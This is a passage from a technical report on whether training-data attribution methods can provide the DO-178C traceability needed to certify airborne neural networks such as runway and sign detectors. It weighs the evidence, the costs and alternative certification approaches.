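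3. It keeps the source file and row numbers of the data, along with the processing steps applied to them.
4. When a user asks about an output, it compares that output's compressed gradient with the stored ones, corrects for curvature, and looks up the source rows of the highest-scoring examples.

The user can ask about new outputs later without reprocessing the training data. Recording added 2.6% to the time to fine-tune a language model with 1 billion parameters, and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The best configuration of LogIX, a competing tool, added 10.7% and 27.0%.

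Traceprop's scores were about as accurate as LogIX's on Nautiyal's small language model, with LDS values of 0.641 and 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. There is no such evidence for larger models.

Nautiyal also tested whether the software could identify the right source among several tables of data. On three of four data sets, it did so 4 to 16 percentage points more often than a simple method based on gradient size. On the fourth, it showed no advantage. The data sets contained records of loans, criminal cases and bank customers, so the results are little evidence of how the software would perform on images.

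Many image networks use batch normalisation, which adjusts each image's values according to the other images in the batch. Traceprop's method of separating the examples' gradients does not work for these networks. Nautiyal recommends either TRAK or a version of Traceprop that records only the average gradient of each batch. The second option would make it hard to tell image 212 from the other 12 images in its batch.

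Such a record would support DM-07-4, which covers tracing data sets to their sources, and would add an estimated link from the data to the model's behaviour.

### Cheaper methods at the same total cost

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should have to beat cheaper ways of choosing data when both have the same total budget. Attribution's budget should cover calculating the scores, testing the resulting ideas and paying people to inspect examples. A competing method should be able to spend the same amount on, for instance, more training data. Their November 2026 paper is about the original training of language models and reports no new experiments.

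By this standard, the case for using attribution as a general way to find wrong labels is weak, because gradient size did equally well in Nautiyal's test. The robot experiments are more favourable, but scoring the demonstrations took about as much computing as training the policy. A fair test would give the other methods the same amount of computing, perhaps to train on several selections of demonstrations and compare the results.

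Matlin and colleagues think the distinctive value of attribution is explanation. A ranking applies only to the training run it was computed for. But if an engineer can work out why the top-ranked examples matter, this may lead to a rule that also works for new data without further attribution. For the runway detector, the rule might be that labellers must mark the start of the runway and never the end of the pavement. The company could add this rule to its data quality requirements under DA-04 and check every later delivery against it.

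Such an explanation needs its own evidence. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between showing that data contributed to a behaviour, finding a plausible reason for it, predicting new results and showing that a change in the data helps. Flight 31's high score would support only the claim that the flight's data contributed. To test the explanation, the engineer could predict which other airports the detector should misread if it has learned to look for the end of the pavement. If the company then corrected the labels and the detector improved, that would show that the correction helped, but the explanation could still be wrong.

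This demanding standard suits developers who mainly want a better model. A certification engineer might accept a method that takes more resources if it provides an explanation that less intensive methods don't, as long as someone has tested that explanation.

### Aviation data

Published uses of attribution in aviation are rare. *Leveraging Influence Functions for Dataset Exploration and Cleaning* applies influence functions to a neural network that imitates ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The aim was to explore regions of the data that are complex for the network, so that an expert could examine them. This could help verify data under DM-07 and analyze a model's errors under LM-08.

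Unlike the networks in a camera-based system, those in ACAS Xu learn from tables of calculated advice, so their training data contains no photographs or human labelling errors. An engineer can look up the correct answer for any entry. No published study appears to have used attribution to find and correct faulty training data for an airborne camera system, such as a runway or sign detector.

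## Whether attribution serves each purpose of traceability

Attribution can help a company find and correct faulty data, but DO-178C doesn't require trace links for that purpose. An attribution trace could serve some of the five purposes of those links but not others.

### Showing that every requirement has an implementation

An empty cell in the landing-gear table shows that a function is missing, but attribution rarely leaves a cell empty. An engineer can write a query for any requirement, and the method will rank all the training images for it even if the network fails the requirement completely. Ignoring images whose influence falls below a threshold would leave some cells empty. But redundant images can each have almost no effect, so an empty cell could mean either that the company collected no suitable images or that it collected many redundant ones.

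Scoring groups of images avoids much of this problem. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, describes a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways position and heading on the runway from a camera image. It reports results for five versions of the network, four trained on images from a single condition and the fifth on all the images together. The table gives the combined squared error of the two outputs.

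| Trained on | Tested in the afternoon | Tested in the morning | Tested under overcast sky | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues use these figures to show how well the network generalises, but they also provide a rough attribution to groups of images. Night images clearly matter for performance at night. The other images seem to help at night too, since including them reduced the error from 21.6 to 15.7. A trace based on tags would link a night requirement only to night images and leave out the others' contribution. Under an overcast sky, however, the network trained on everything did worse than the one trained only on overcast images.

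The comparison is confounded because the fifth network had four times as many images and the same number of passes through them, so it probably also trained for more steps. A company would have to train a network without the night images to learn what they contribute to the final one.

Group effects could therefore show that the images for a condition contribute to performance in that condition, but not that the performance is good enough. Even the network trained on all four conditions has an error at night four to six times as large as in the other conditions, and only a test against the requirement can settle whether that is acceptable. For this purpose, attribution works for whole conditions when combined with tests, but it doesn't work for single images.

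### Exposing behaviour that no requirement calls for

A reviewer can identify line 43 in the landing-gear program by checking each line for a corresponding requirement. The High Confidence Software and Systems Conference's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* (2022) contrasts this with machine learning, where unintended behaviour may emerge from the training data and doesn't correspond to a particular line of code.

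A company could instead list its training images and look for a requirement behind each one. An image without a requirement would be the equivalent of line 43. But even a complete list would not reveal anything unwanted that the network learned from images with valid requirements. For example, the pictures of red signs in front of dark grass all belong in the data set, even if the network learns from them to rely on the grass.

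Once someone had noticed the problem, attribution could connect it to the pictures. Kowal and colleagues' experiment with a secret trigger suggests that engineers can sometimes find such behaviour without knowing what to look for. However, this purpose requires a complete search, and finding one hidden behaviour doesn't show that there are no others, so attribution can't replace a code trace here. This is its most serious failure, because DO-178C's step from correct software to safe software depends on a complete search.

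### Connecting tests to requirements

When test T3 fails, trace links lead the engineer to the code and the requirement. Attribution can lead the engineer from a failed test to training examples, as it did for Agia and colleagues' book-pulling robot. This is the purpose attribution serves best, provided the company confirms the result by retraining.

The links also help engineers find code that no test has run. Attribution might partly replace the links for this purpose. If an image has high self-influence but hardly affects any test result, the network may have learned something from it that the tests never exercise. The company could inspect such images and write tests for what they show. This method would miss anything the network learned from many similar images, because each would have low self-influence. Attribution might therefore help the company find useful new tests, but it couldn't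 show that the tests are complete.

### Finding what a change affects

Attribution seems well suited to this purpose, since its scores predict what a change in the data would do. If a company corrects the labels from flight 31, the scores can indicate which requirements the new detector will meet more or less well.

In an ordinary project, however, such predictions save work because engineers can limit new tests to the affected code. Retraining, by contrast, can change every parameter and therefore any behaviour, including behaviour for which nobody calculated a score. The company should rerun all its tests on stored images anyway, which takes little time compared with training. The predictions would be more useful for deciding which flight tests to repeat first.

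Some changes to a network also involve no training example. Before installing a network on board, engineers may convert its parameters from 32-bit decimal numbers to 8-bit integers to make it run faster. Cima and colleagues warn that optimising a network after training can change its behaviour significantly. Attribution scores for the trained model do not cover this step, so the company would have to check that the converted model still makes the error under investigation.

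The trace would also go out of date when the model is retrained. Zietsman describes a precedent in DO-330, the standard for approving software tools used in certification. A tool loses its approval if its operating environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A similar rule would suit attribution. Scores from before retraining would be invalid unless the company showed that they still held.

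### Letting a reviewer follow the reasoning

A reviewer can read line 42 next to its requirement and judge whether the line implements it. An attribution link consists of a training image, a query and a score. The reviewer can check the score by retraining without the image, which is a stricter test than most trace links allow. Retraining can show that the image affected the output, but the reviewer has nothing to read that explains how. The engineer's explanation for flight 31's high score was a guess, and another engineer might have guessed differently.

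The reviewer would also have to trust the software that calculates the scores. Dmitriev and colleagues plan to have their tool for linking data to requirements formally qualified, and attribution software would probably need the same treatment. Regulators have little guidance on how much weight to give attribution results. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists traceability as evidence only "where applicable" and leaves open how much evidence is sufficient.

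### Objections to using scores as links

Almost every training image affects almost every parameter, so an attribution link is a matter of degree, whereas an engineer records a code link as present or absent. The best response to this problem is to attribute behaviour to the conditions in the ODD. For a later version of the sign detector, Dmitriev and colleagues wrote data requirements for 20 conditions: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. A company could train the detector once on all the data and once without each condition, then test all 21 detectors in every condition. This would give a table of 400 effects, which a person could review. Repeated runs would show which effects are larger than the variation between runs. Removing a condition also makes the data set smaller, so the company should compare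 each effect with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

This answers the objection well for conditions that someone has listed. It would not have found the faulty labels from flight 31, because they came from one contractor, and the contractor is not an operating condition. The company should therefore also use its lineage records to group images by labeller, camera and flight. A fault spread thinly across all these groups could still go unnoticed.

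Another objection is that an engineer must choose a query before calculating any scores, so behaviour that nobody thought to ask about stays hidden. A company could respond by asking systematically. The 20 conditions combine into

$$3 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}296 \text{ cells},$$

and the company could write a query for each one. Computing time need not be an obstacle, because the same retrained detectors can answer any number of queries. The shortage of pictures is a bigger problem. The original detector's 150 test pictures would leave at least 1,146 cells empty.

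Even a full set of queries would cover only the parameters the company had listed, which do not include the colour of the grass. The objection therefore still applies to behaviour that depends on something outside the ODD description. Requirements-based tests of ordinary software have the same gap, but engineers can also work backwards from the code, which contains everything the program can do in a form they can read.

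Behaviour also has causes other than training examples. For the runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, these include pretraining, random changes to the images, and the choice of loss and architecture. Its developers set a limit of 90,000 training steps but kept the parameters from around step 50,000, where the loss on 4,067 validation images was lowest. Those images helped determine the final detector, but attribution would give them no score because the network never trained on them. In Paul and colleagues' system, software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 pixels before the network processes it. If that step removes a detail the network needs, no training image is responsible for the error.

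Missing data is harder to trace because an absent image cannot have a score. Attribution can still hint at what is missing, as it did in Koh and Liang's hospital records, where the few remaining children had high scores. An engineer can also estimate what adding a particular image would do. For the other causes, the company can run the same kind of experiment on something other than data, for example by changing the loss, retraining and comparing the results. Engineers can therefore investigate such causes, but scores for training examples leave them out. An attribution trace would need a record of design decisions beside it, like the version history that Aravantinos and Diehl propose.

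The last objection, that attribution doesn't show that an output is correct, also applies to code traces, so it isn't an argument against attribution in particular. If the programmer had typed 50 instead of 500 in line 40, the link from L1 to line 40 would still exist, and only a review or a test would catch the mistake.

A reviewer who follows a code link to line 40 can see the wrong number, whereas one who follows an attribution link can check the label on an image. Correct labels do not guarantee a correct network. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) gives the example of a drone that uses a network to recognise when it is landing. During a very smooth landing in wet conditions, its sensor readings may resemble those of a drone in the air. The label "Landing" is right, but the network may be unable to tell the two situations apart. The drone might need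 another sensor, and reviewing the training examples one at a time would not reveal that.

### Training data as part of the design

Certification researchers have proposed several ways to approve a network without tracing its behaviour to training examples. One is to treat the training data with the same care as a design document. Cima and colleagues write that in machine learning, data and code together drive the function, whereas code alone did before, so their W-shaped process includes an independent check of the data against requirements. Durand and colleagues attribute to Gariel and colleagues the more specific proposal to handle training data exactly like aeronautical design data.

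Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, go further and call training data an abstract form of low-level requirements, because it determines what the trained network does. They turn DO-178C's seven checks on low-level requirements into nine areas in which a company needs confidence in its data. For traceability, the company needs confidence that the data relates to the intent of the high-level requirements. For accuracy and consistency, it needs confidence that the data has the correct format and meaning and that examples do not contradict each other. Banks and Ashmore consider the nine areas necessary but do not claim they are sufficient.

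Researchers disagree about where the data belongs in the chain of requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues treat data sets as high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level ones. Paul and colleagues compare low-level requirements to the algorithm the network has learned, but they also write a low-level requirement that the training data include altered images covering every known, non-malicious variation that could affect the output. Each level has its own objectives, so a company could change what it has to prove by choosing a different analogy.

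All these versions give up the link from the data to the network's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge this drawback. They thought current practice could not adequately show that a learned component satisfies its safety requirements, or predict its hazardous behaviours well enough. Attribution could help this position more than any other, because it estimates the link that the position lacks.

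### The Level D argument and its extension to Level C

Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the need for a link at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. Their argument has five steps:

1. The company trains the network during system development, before software development begins.
2. The written requirements for the network serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements, so the trace between these two levels needs no further work.
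3. The software team receives the trained network and uses it as its low-level requirements. This is possible because a network consists of simple arithmetic from which programmers can write code. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, contains a similar example.
4. The company tests the finished program against the written requirements.
5. The objective of tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones does not apply at Level D, so nobody has to trace the network's parameters.

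Dmitriev and colleagues' argument is a sound reading of the standard, but it makes the network no easier to understand, and they do not claim that it does. They place the untraceable part at a level of detail that the standard does not require anyone to examine for Level D software. The company gives up any explanation of how the network meets its requirements and relies on tests to show that it does. It also cannot find unintended functions by looking for code that the tests never ran. The standard allows much the same loss for ordinary Level D software.

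The argument no longer holds at Level C, where the traceability objective applies. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev and colleagues therefore add a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. Different people developed the networks, using different programming languages, architectures and flight simulators. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or if their boxes around it overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This design allows the whole system to meet Level C while each network needs to meet only Level D.

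The researchers examined 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network models instead of the final code, and justified five through the two-network design. Traceability from low-level to high-level requirements was among those five, and they found no corresponding objective in the version of EASA's guidance they used.

This approach relies on agreement between two networks instead of an explanation of one. Agreement is weaker evidence if both networks can make the same mistake, which is why the separate data sets matter. The monitor must also allow some disagreement, or the system would rarely produce an output. To keep the system available more than 95% of the time, Dmitriev and colleagues set the required overlap between the two networks' boxes at 0.32, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the boxes cover.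 Two boxes of equal size pass even if only half of each lies inside the other.

### Overarching properties

Instead of fitting a network into DO-178C, an applicant could argue from three overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving new technologies. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, define them in roughly these terms:

- **Intent:** the written description of the intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want.
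- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to that description under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity has much the same aim as the search for code like line 43, but it allows extra parts if they are harmless. Harmlessness is difficult to show for a network whose parts engineers cannot trace to requirements, so Paul and colleagues argue from possible failures instead. The company identifies every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then counters each with a requirement for the network or for the systems that use its output.

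Paul and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical system that they assume to be Level A. It has three cameras, each with its own network. If all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce a failure. This requirement would not catch a mistake that all three networks made, which is a realistic risk if they learned from the same images. The approach does without a complete account of what the network contains, but it depends on a complete account of what could go wrong, and Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that an analysis has found all possible failures.

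Attribution could give such an argument limited support. For example, Paul and colleagues' case for Intent requires development data to be free of incorrect samples, and influence scores can help find some of the incorrect ones.

Case studies suggest that the properties are good at revealing weaknesses. Daw and Holloway report that researchers studying a battery monitor established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because the data did not fully represent real use. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied both the properties and EASA's guidance to a system that recognises lights and other devices by their electrical behaviour. The system met key objectives in the guidance, but applying the properties helped uncover several reasons to doubt the argument for its safety.

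### Testing, bounds and monitoring

Durand and colleagues would leave the network unexplained and estimate how often it fails across the ODD. They think explanations may help during development or after an accident but are unnecessary for certification. Cima and colleagues' approach adds generalisation guarantees and a monitor that checks during flight whether the camera images still resemble the data for which those guarantees hold. Such guarantees can be very weak, as they were for the sign detector.

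This position has the advantage of measuring performance directly, which no trace does. Its main difficulty is rare failures. If $n$ independent approaches all succeed, a company can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about $3/n$. Showing that the runway detector meets its limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches would therefore take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. For catastrophic failures, Durand and colleagues list a limit of one in a billion, which would take about three billion to show.

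They need far fewer simulated approaches because an algorithm chooses the ones that reveal most about where the detector fails. The result depends on the simulator and on the conditions it varies. Their worked example varies only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. A detector that relied on dark grass would pass if the simulator always showed dark grass. Anyone who takes this position gives up any account of what the network learned, and with it a way to discover that the test conditions were too narrow.

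### Moving the requirement to the documents

Zietsman accepts that traceability breaks down for AI systems and proposes applying its principles to the documents that govern them, such as system prompts, which contain a developer's standing instructions to a language model. Each document should state what counts as success, how people will verify it, and when the document must be reviewed. Of 34 such documents, 32 scored below half marks on Zietsman's scale, and none stated when it would go out of date. Zietsman acknowledges that these results do not validate the scale, since the same person designed it and used it to find the shortcomings.

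The proposal drops the link between a requirement and what the system does. Zietsman agrees that a complete document cannot control a system's behaviour, but argues that people can at least use it to decide when to review the system. Zietsman attributes the breakdown mainly to AI systems that can give different outputs for the same input, but this diagnosis fits flight networks poorly. The frozen networks that Durand and colleagues study give the same output every time, and their parameters are still untraceable because a learning algorithm set them. A sign detector also has no system prompt. Its closest equivalents are the ODD and the data quality requirements, which EASA's guidance already covers.
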